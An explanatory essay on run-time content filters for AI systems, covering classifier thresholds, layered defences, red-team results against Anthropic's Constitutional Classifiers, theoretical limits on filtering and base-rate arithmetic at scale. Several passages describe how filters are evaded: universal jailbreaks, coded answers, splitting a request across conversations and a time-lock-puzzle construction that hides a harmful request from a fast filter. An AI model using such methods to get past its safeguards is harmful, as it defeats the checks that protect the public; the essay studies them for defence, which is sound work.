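# Run-time content filters for AI systems: can they prevent harm at scale after deployment?

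## What run-time filters are and where they sit

A run-time filter is an automatic check on the requests people send to an AI system, or on the answers it returns, while the system is in use. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use these filters to stop users from getting, for example, working instructions for a biological weapon. The filter is separate software that blocks, diverts or records particular exchanges without changing the model. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists "detection and intervention" separately from refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.

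Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how separate a model is from its safeguards. Anthropic releases the same model under both names, with a different level of safeguards for each. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other dual-use fields, where the same knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses.

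### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most filters are classifiers, which are models that score how likely a piece of content is to belong to some class, here harmful content. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a classifier must learn that recipes for mustard are acceptable but recipes for mustard gas are not.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1. A question about grinding mustard seeds gets 0.02 and a plain request for the gas recipe gets 0.97. A history student who wants to know how the gas injured soldiers in the First World War gets 0.55. The company then picks a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks the content or passes it on for a closer look. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization (2022)* gives the usual formal definition of moderation as a function that returns 1 if content $x$ is harmful under a policy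 $p$, and 0 otherwise. A classifier can only approximate that function. If $s_p(x)$ is its score and $t$ the threshold, what the filter computes is

$$\text{flag}(x) = \begin{cases} 1, & \text{if } s_p(x) > t, \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $t = 0.5$, the filter blocks the history student's request, which is a false positive (harmless content that the filter flags). Raising $t$ to 0.7 lets that request through, but it also lets through a vaguely worded request for the recipe that scores 0.65. The second request is a false negative (harmful content that the filter does not flag). For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

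The right threshold for a filter depends on the policy it enforces. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report (2025)* describes a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify another model's requests and answers. It sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and operators can count controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team tested both modes on public collections of labelled prompts and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught and the share of flags that are correct into a single number up to 100. On the ToxicChat collection, the largest version scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On the Aegis collection, the same version scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. The better mode changed because the people who labelled the two collections had drawn the line between safe and unsafe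 in different places.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past an AI system's safeguards. One that yields only a single dangerous recipe is a limited failure. Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful questions in a domain. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why: the experts Anthropic consulted thought that an AI model would contribute to a weapon mainly by helping over a long time and through repeated exchanges. The company therefore does not aim its filters at single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a known nerve agent, though the filters often block those too.

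### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a paper on a respiratory virus and asks a chatbot why an experiment based on it keeps failing. The user may be a doctoral student, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists this kind of troubleshooting as dual-use help that the company's filters restrict for ordinary accounts.

The developer applies the first safeguard when selecting the training data, long before the user types anything. OpenAI runs safety classifiers over that data to reduce harmful material in it. These classifiers examine documents, and only the developer controls them. A change to the selection reaches users only when the developer trains a model on the new data, so this layer is the slowest to change.

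The next layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on example conversations. For biology, OpenAI uses a mix of real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples that cover dangerous agents and high-risk laboratory work. Improvements usually arrive with a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. The two models' system cards came out eight weeks apart, but the work probably took longer, since a developer can start training the next model before releasing the current one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial exception, a second, more cautious refusal boundary that the company trained into Astra and can switch on at run time for riskier settings.

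Run-time filters start working when the user sends a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the request check on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 covers everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The virus paper alone could trigger it, even if the question were innocuous. OpenAI first runs a fast classifier that detects only whether the topic is biological, chemical or cyber, then sends what it flags to a slower model that reasons about the content.

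The company that serves the model controls this check. That is often the developer, but a business that builds a product on an openly available model can install its own guard model and set its own threshold. Changing a filter is much faster than retraining a model. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on severity, though this was a target, not a record of past response times. A company can also update the filter without changing the model, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with the biology classifier on Fable. The update applied first to Anthropic's own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow.

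If the request passes, the model starts to write. On some models, OpenAI monitors this stage with classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it resume. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one. They are therefore tied more closely to the release schedule than text filters are.

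The check on the answer examines the finished or half-finished text. It is needed because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. Who controls this check and how quickly it can be changed are much the same as for the check on the request. Using both seems to help, at least in biology. On a deliberately hard set of test cases, OpenAI reports that its monitors caught 87.7% of harmful biology prompts, 89.7% of harmful biology answers and 94.8% overall, presumably because a conversation missed by one check can still be caught by the other. In cybersecurity the gain was slight, with 74.9% of prompts, 79.8% of answers and 80.6% overall caught.

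A company can also check conversations after they end. Anthropic runs slower, more accurate classifiers over stored conversations. These can use more computing power because nobody is waiting for the result, but they cannot stop the conversation they examine. They also depend on the company keeping the data, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable users had to accept 30 days of retention. OpenAI also looks at whole accounts for patterns that no single message would reveal, and sends some accounts to human reviewers. The company sets these rules itself and can revise them without retraining the main model.

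Developers stack the layers this way so that if one fails, it does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report (2025)* calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

### What can follow a flag

A score above the threshold does not have to end in a refusal. Companies currently choose among several responses, sometimes within one product:

- They can refuse before any of the answer appears.
- They can stop the answer partway, so that the user is left with its opening.
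- They can fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model. On Fable, Anthropic does this by default, with a notice and a label on the reply.
- They can warn the user and wait. A Fable user who has turned automatic switching off gets a paused conversation and can edit the message or take it to another model.
- They can let the exchange go ahead and log it for review, which may later lead to action against the account.

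Anthropic also announced a plan in June 2026 to limit some answers about AI development without telling the user, but later withdrew it. Willison (2026), a software developer who objected to the idea, thought this was the first time the company had announced such silent interventions, and reported that Anthropic dropped the plan because of researchers' outrage.

### Moderating posts and filtering answers

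Run-time filters do a different job from the classifiers that social networks have used for years. Social networks screen some uploads before publication, but the familiar remedy is for a classifier or moderator to remove a post afterwards. Readers can report what the software missed, and a moderator can reverse a mistake the next day. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who has no reason to report it if it is what they wanted. Once they have copied the text, deleting it achieves nothing. The filter therefore has to work before or during delivery, while the user waits. But the operator has the request as well as the answer, and can stop the answer while the model is still producing it.

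Inan and colleagues tried existing moderation services as chatbot filters and found several shortcomings. None distinguished between the user's words and the assistant's, although users mostly ask for help and assistants mostly give it. Each service enforced a fixed policy, customers could not retrain any of them for their own purposes, and all relied on small models. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that classifiers trained on public datasets, made up largely of short passages from Wikipedia and Twitter, did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where inputs were usually much longer.

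### A short history

Early tools were built for online discussion. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored reader comments for toxicity. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier covered more kinds of content, giving each text separate scores for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and for the most severe forms of the first three.

Markov and colleagues had trouble finding enough examples of undesired content to train their classifier. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. Labelling only random prompts would have wasted nearly all the effort, so the team also selected prompts that the current classifier scored high or near 0.5, where it was least certain. This found up to 22 times more undesired material. One early version, for example, rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, because the training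 data had linked mentions of the group with abuse of it. To correct such errors, the team added artificial sentences that applied the same insults to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that neither the insult nor the group was enough by itself to produce a high score.

Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, uses a seven-billion-parameter language model in place of a small specialised classifier. The operator gives it a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and it outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to that first word serves as the score. Inan and colleagues trained it on roughly three-quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and it matched or beat the available moderation tools on two public benchmarks. Meta published the weights, so anyone could run or adapt it.

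Both systems looked mainly for content that an attentive layperson could recognise. In 2025 the focus shifted towards expert knowledge, where a dangerous answer can look like ordinary science. In February Anthropic described classifiers trained from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Its Claude model used the list to generate many artificial requests and answers, which the researchers then varied by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

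The company deployed filters of this type that May with Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones in internal tests at advising novices on producing biological weapons (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the filters but added them as a precaution, at first only for biological weapons. By the autumn of 2026, the filters on Fable also covered offensive cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, and some technical work on building frontier language models.

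## Why filters are called a final barrier and not a replacement for training

The models behind these filters are usually trained to refuse the same requests that the filters screen for, and developers keep both layers on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls making the underlying model safer "a first line of defence". Run-time filters are the last automatic check before an answer reaches the user, and the phrase "final barrier" describes that position. Whether filters could also replace training depends on how the two layers fail.

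### The arithmetic of defence in depth

The case for layers assumes that no safeguard is perfect and that different kinds of safeguards fail on different attacks. The evidence so far supports the first assumption. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that a red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had jailbroken every model it had tried. If the second assumption also holds, an attacker needs a method that beats all the safeguards at once, and such methods should be rarer than methods that beat any one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain this with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

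Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts. Refusal training stops 90% of them, which leaves 100. If the filter stops 95% of those, 5 attempts succeed, or 0.5% of the total:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{training misses}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{training misses}) = 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

The last factor is easy to get wrong. A company that tests its filter separately may find that it stops 95% of all 1,000 attempts, but that result does not show which 50 it misses. If the misses are spread evenly, 5 of them are among the 100 attempts that training also misses, and the total is again 0.5%. If all 50 are among those 100, the total is 5%, and training has added nothing because the filter alone would have let through the same 50. Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, in which ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the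 failures are independent, and once in ten if they always coincide.

OpenAI's results for its two text checks suggest that layers of protection often miss the same cases. In biology, the checks on prompts and answers missed 12.3% and 10.3% of harmful cases. If those misses were independent, about 1.3% of harmful cases would get past both, but the combined system missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independence would predict about 5.1%, and the actual figure was 19.4%. The test cases were hard, which tends to make misses coincide. The overlap may also be smaller between a filter and refusal training, which probably resemble each other less than two filters do.

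It is harder to say how often a filter and refusal training fail on the same requests. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many failures are shared, but they studied methods of training and designing models and did not cover monitoring. There is some reason to expect a filter's failures to differ, since the main model has to be helpful as well as safe, while a classifier only has to produce a score. But the two are often built from related models, so wording that disguises a request's purpose might well get past both. In an early Anthropic prototype, for example, the classifiers were further-trained copies of the model they guarded.

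All these percentages also describe a fixed set of attacks. A persistent attacker adapts to what works, and so ends up searching for the overlap.

### A test with Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of early 2025 put numbers on both layers, because the company attacked the same model with and without them.

These classifiers are based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, for example, it allowed explaining the properties of household chemicals but not purifying restricted ones. The researchers generated the artificial examples with a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary Claude model would have refused much of the work. Another model removed any remaining refusals. The researchers also used a model to create new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and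 they added harmless queries to limit false positives. They then fine-tuned (trained further) the small Claude 3.5 Haiku model on this material to make two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, which guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic then ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts against the system. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. If Claude still refused every prompt it had refused without classifiers, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that training had let through, the same share as the filter in the worked example. But training stopped 14% of the attacks, compared with 90% in that example.

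The 14% figure understates what training does in general. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks on language models, so Anthropic had in effect selected them for their ability to defeat training. Claude would rarely answer a plain request for a nerve agent recipe. Training can also improve. In 2026, OpenAI reported a 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra. That test used different attacks in a different field, so the two numbers are not comparable, but the result suggests that a trained model can refuse more than 14% of attacks.

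A smaller experiment tested the layers separately. Anthropic had invited outside red-teamers to attack a prototype that guarded Claude with classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It later ran a random sample of their prompts against four versions of the system. An attack counted as a success if the answer had at least half the detail that a model without refusal training would normally give.

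| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Share of remaining attacks that the new layer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | about 13% |
| Refusal training and request filter | 2% | about 86% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% | 75% |

The first row is low because the red-teamers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model seldom gave a useful answer. The prototype also succeeded partly by overblocking, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version let through fewer of these attacks with a false-positive rate of about 1.7%, though nobody had designed the attacks to beat it.

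People found it hard, but not impossible, to get past the filters. In the prototype trial, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened an improved system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days. Four participants then got it to answer all eight, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. It recommends using them with other defences.

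"Secondary" is therefore the wrong word for these filters if it means less effective. Davies saw a similar pattern across the industry. The institute's team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Davies credited this more to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training for robustness, than to any general gain in the models' intelligence. But the filters in Anthropic's layered comparison were always used with a model that had refusal training. To argue that filters can replace that training, one would need results for the same filters on a model without it, which the company did not report.

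### Narrow scope

Filters of this kind work partly because they target a narrow range of content. A list of rules about restricted chemicals is much easier to write, and to train a classifier on, than a list that covers everything a chatbot should not do. The drawback is weaker protection against other harms. Davies reports that getting past one model's safeguards took about five hours for the biological misuse that the developer had chosen to defend against, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful requests.

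Refusal training is the main safeguard outside the domains chosen for filtering. It teaches the model to refuse requests for help with stalking a former partner or defrauding an elderly relative, even if no one has built a classifier for either. A company could add more filters, but each one would add false positives and use more computing power. A trained model may also generalise from the examples it has seen to requests the developer never anticipated, though it does not always do so. Anthropic found in early experiments that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to code, which was one of its reasons for turning to classifiers.

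### What the impossibility results prove

Results from theoretical computer science would limit even a filter with unlimited scope. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines an ideal filter as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to the permitted set $P$ and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text. The paper then examines whether such a function can exist when $P$ depends on a text's meaning rather than the words it contains.

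Glukhov and colleagues first consider a provider that wants to forbid code according to what it does when run. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide this correctly for every possible program, unless the policy allows all behaviours or none. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, not to real computers, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

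The other main result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible code the user specifies, and that a forbidden text in coded form is still forbidden if the recipient can decode it. The filter receives only the answer, with no information about which codes the user knows. For any harmless-looking answer, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that answer. Because the filter can never rule this out, it must permit every answer or none to be consistent.

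The proof allows any code, including one that pairs a particular poison recipe with a particular poem. To construct that pairing, a user would already need to know the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually lack this knowledge and would have to rely on general-purpose codes. These codes often produce strange-looking text or require instructions that a request filter can detect. For this reason, Anthropic trained its request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication.

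Glukhov and colleagues also describe a problem that does not depend on codes. A user can ask for harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that checks one text at a time cannot detect this, but the user must know how the parts fit together.

The strict result about answers does not cover a filter that reads the request and the answer together, though such a filter still faces the problems with programs and with harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues do not consider filters that read a model's internal activations. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, described in January 2026, use both approaches. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by limiting who can access what and monitoring users.

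Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, find a different obstacle, which is computing time. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model it guards.
- Its builders can send the model test prompts during training, but the filter cannot examine the model's internal workings when in use.
- There are many different harmless prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
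- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that one person can create quickly but that take anyone else a fixed, long time to solve.

The best-known time-lock puzzle multiplies two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

for some random number $r$. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square $r$ and then keep squaring the result, $t$ times in all, and extra computers do not help because each step needs the one before. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. They first reduce the exponent, computing $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$, and then need only $r^e \bmod n$, which is quick. If $t$ is set correctly, the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not.

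In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a puzzle unlocks it. The result looks like random digits. A text generator uses random digits to choose its words, so the attacker gives it the encrypted request instead, and it writes an ordinary-looking prompt. A specially constructed model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden request. No filter much faster than that model can tell such prompts from harmless ones. Another theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, which can fail even if they run for longer than the model. But for that theorem, Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the standard of harm around a hidden puzzle.

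Ball and colleagues admit that their models behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. This is a fair warning, but they also conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. The theorems do not establish this, because they show only that some models cannot be filtered in this way, not that Claude or GPT is one of them.

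The theorem's assumption about speed deserves more attention than the puzzles. Anthropic's prototype did not satisfy it, since its classifiers came from the same model they guarded. The lower-compute version, in which Haiku guards Sonnet, comes closer. Companies have good commercial reasons to make filters small, which makes the theorem more likely to apply. The theorem does not cover a filter that is as powerful as the model or has access to its activations.

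*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more exact statement of the general limit. For a model that can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden texts and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that do harm when run does not, so every filter for that ban will be wrong about infinitely many texts. If answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter for such a ban exists in principle, but no general procedure can construct it from that maximum.

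Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare in use, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. They add that a low average is little comfort against an adversary. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden answer past the filter, and $\lambda$ the least harm such an answer does. Then

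$$\text{expected loss per use} \geq \alpha \sigma \lambda,$$

however well the filter handles everyone else. A filter could be right about 99.99% of all traffic and still have a $\sigma$ close to 1 for someone who has found a universal jailbreak.

These results don't show that refusal training is more reliable than a filter. A model deciding whether to refuse is also running an algorithm, so the limits on what algorithms can decide apply to it too. Only Ball and colleagues offer a formal reason to put some of the judgement inside the model. The other results support the premise that no single layer can be perfect.

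### Open weights and removing knowledge from the training data

A run-time filter protects a copy of a model only if whoever runs that copy also runs the filter. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Davies reports much less progress in defending models whose weights attackers can alter.

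Refusal training does not solve this problem, because users can undo it with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for making models resistant to such tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. Anthropic notes that it is also hard with current methods to remove dangerous knowledge completely from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. The remaining option is never to teach the model that knowledge, because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, users cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

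O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched the training data for documents containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. In the simplest version, they deleted every match, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In another version, for the later stage of training, they ran the matches through a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

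O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This is still modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and they say that someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, perhaps costing tens of thousands of dollars.

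When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, models trained on filtered data could use it about as easily as the unfiltered model, a weakness that matters more for chatbots with web search. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. Data filtering also seems to work for facts but not for dispositions. Models trained without toxic text can still produce insults, and may be worse at refusing, perhaps because they have learned less about what to avoid.

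More recent work makes filtering training data look more effective at removing knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens where earlier researchers removed whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, which goes against the worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained a model to become worse at medical text while learning everything else. Restoring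 the knowledge then took more than 20 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as after filtering alone.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data may not keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, from its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning may restore the missing capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, a simple classifier using Evo 2's activations could predict how virulent a virus was about as well as one using the activations of a model trained on unfiltered data. Biology is apparently regular enough that a model can learn something about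 dangerous viruses from other genomes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether language models can acquire unsafe capabilities from harmless data in the same way.

It is also hard to know what the largest developers do to filter training data. OpenAI has said it filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weights model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about this work, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

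Data filters and guard models detect different things. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters for training data with three guard models and found that the data filters missed most of what the guard models flagged about privacy, intellectual property and politics. Differences like this make layers useful. However, layers can share false positives as well as false negatives. The guard models' results correlated with those of a simple list of banned words, and earlier research had found that such lists remove harmless writing by sex educators and queer people.

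For a company that keeps its weights private, removing knowledge from a model has a further drawback, because legitimate researchers lose access to it too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the dual-use material and giving trusted users that material through a separate database. The company would still need a way to decide which users and requests qualify.

### Speed, and what comes after the filter

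The best argument for giving filters a larger role is that companies can change them quickly. An operator can in principle move a threshold within hours. Anthropic calls data filtering less flexible than its classifiers, and it built the chemical-weapons classifier by writing a new constitution and rerunning the same process. Companies can also vary filters by customer, as Anthropic does by selling one model as both Fable and Mythos.

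When a new kind of misuse appears, the company may repair the filter before any other safeguard, but only once it has noticed the problem. Until then, users depend on whatever the model's training happens to cover.

A filter is the last check on a single answer, but other defences follow it. Companies review accounts and close some of them. Someone who does obtain instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practice, and suppliers or the police may notice. They would also have to test the instructions in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic's contestants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough. Anthropic illustrated how the difficulty accumulates over a project with many steps by giving the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, roughly what its most successful red-teamer achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of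 ten steps is then $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which would not be true if the attacker had a universal jailbreak.

Dung and Mai make a related comparison with nuclear power, where reliable operation does not remove the need for surveillance and emergency plans. How much these later defences help depends on the harm. Building a biological weapon takes months of work after the chatbot's last answer, which gives other people time to intervene. If a chatbot tells someone in crisis how to end their life, there may be no time to intervene, and the filter is close to the last barrier.

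Filters can also weaken the defences that come after them. Amer and colleagues warn that withholding permitted information may stop people from recognising a danger or finding a remedy. A hospital toxicologist trying to identify a poison may ask much the same questions as a poisoner, and a filter that blocks both makes the poison harder to identify.

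## How a threshold behaves over millions of conversations

A filter that blocks both the poisoner and the toxicologist could spare some toxicologists with a higher threshold, but it would then let more poisoners through. Two rates describe the result of any threshold $t$:

$$r(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad f(t) = P(s > t \mid \text{harmless})$$

Here $s$ is the filter's score for an exchange (one request and its answer). The catch rate $r$ is the share of harmful exchanges the filter flags, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. A better classifier makes better pairs of $r$ and $f$ possible, but someone still has to choose which pair to use.

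### Choosing the threshold

In theory the choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the score were a true probability $p$ that an exchange is harmful, and let $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{block}}$ be the costs of missing a harmful exchange and of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is then the cheaper option on average when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

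A company that thinks one missed weapons recipe is as bad as 9,999 wrongful refusals should block anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful.

Real scores are seldom true probabilities, partly because they depend on the mix of examples in training. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made the model more permissive, and it passed some borderline items it had previously classified as unsafe. The team used this effect to train pairs of models on different mixtures and labelled content "controversial" where the two disagreed. Switching between the guard model's strict and loose modes therefore works much like moving a threshold.

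A developer can avoid the problem by counting flags instead of interpreting scores. For several of its second-generation classifiers, Anthropic chose the threshold at which the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. With a million conversations, a developer would rank them by score and set the threshold just below the thousandth-highest score. The sample doesn't need to be labeled first, because harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly all the flags are probably false positives. Anthropic then measured how many known attacks each classifier caught at its threshold. Using the same refusal rate for every classifier also makes the comparison fair, because any of them would catch more attacks if it could flag more conversations.

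The sample used to choose a threshold has to be large. In 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.1% produces about 10 flags, and chance will often move that number by three in either direction. The sample also has to resemble the filter's real traffic. Three systems with thresholds chosen on WildChat refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of Anthropic's production traffic, all below the 0.1% target.

### A billion exchanges a day

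Small percentages matter because the volume is so large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have published a daily count since. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that July. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to a Chinese technology site's report on an interview with Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product head (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). If people still send as many messages each, the total is now about 4.4 billion a day.

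Suppose a service handles one billion exchanges a day and one in a million is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. The 0.05% is about the share of production traffic that Anthropic's latest system refused, and the other figures are assumptions.

There are 1,000 harmful exchanges, of which the filter catches 950 and misses 50. It also flags about 500,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

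$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{950}{950 + 500{,}000} \approx 0.0019,$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. Only about one flag in 500 is correct, even though the filter is right about more than 99.9% of all exchanges.

Changing the threshold does not remove the problem. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented rates for a higher and a lower threshold.

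| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed | False positives | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 80% | 0.005% | 200 | 50,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 50 | 500,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Lower | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 5,000,000 | about 1 in 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from the higher setting to the middle one catches another 150 harmful exchanges and adds 3,000 false positives for each one caught. Lowering it again catches only 40 more and adds 112,500 false positives for each. The company that equated one missed recipe with 9,999 wrongful refusals would therefore choose the middle threshold. A company more worried about a catastrophe might accept the lower threshold as a safety margin.

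Precision depends at least as much on the base rate as on the filter. In the sample of OpenAI prompts that Markov and colleagues studied in 2022, 0.017% involved hateful threats. If a filter caught 95% of such threats and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other prompts, the same rates as in the illustration, about one in four of its flags would be correct. If only one exchange in a million were harmful, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless exchange in a million for half its flags to be correct, a rate some 500 times lower than in the illustration. No company publishes a reliable base rate for weapons requests, and it would be hard to measure because a count is most likely to miss the cleverest attackers.

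Whether one correct flag in 500 is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. That rate may be fine if a flag only triggers a second, more careful check. It is far too low to justify closing accounts, and 500,000 flags a day are far too many for people to read while users wait.

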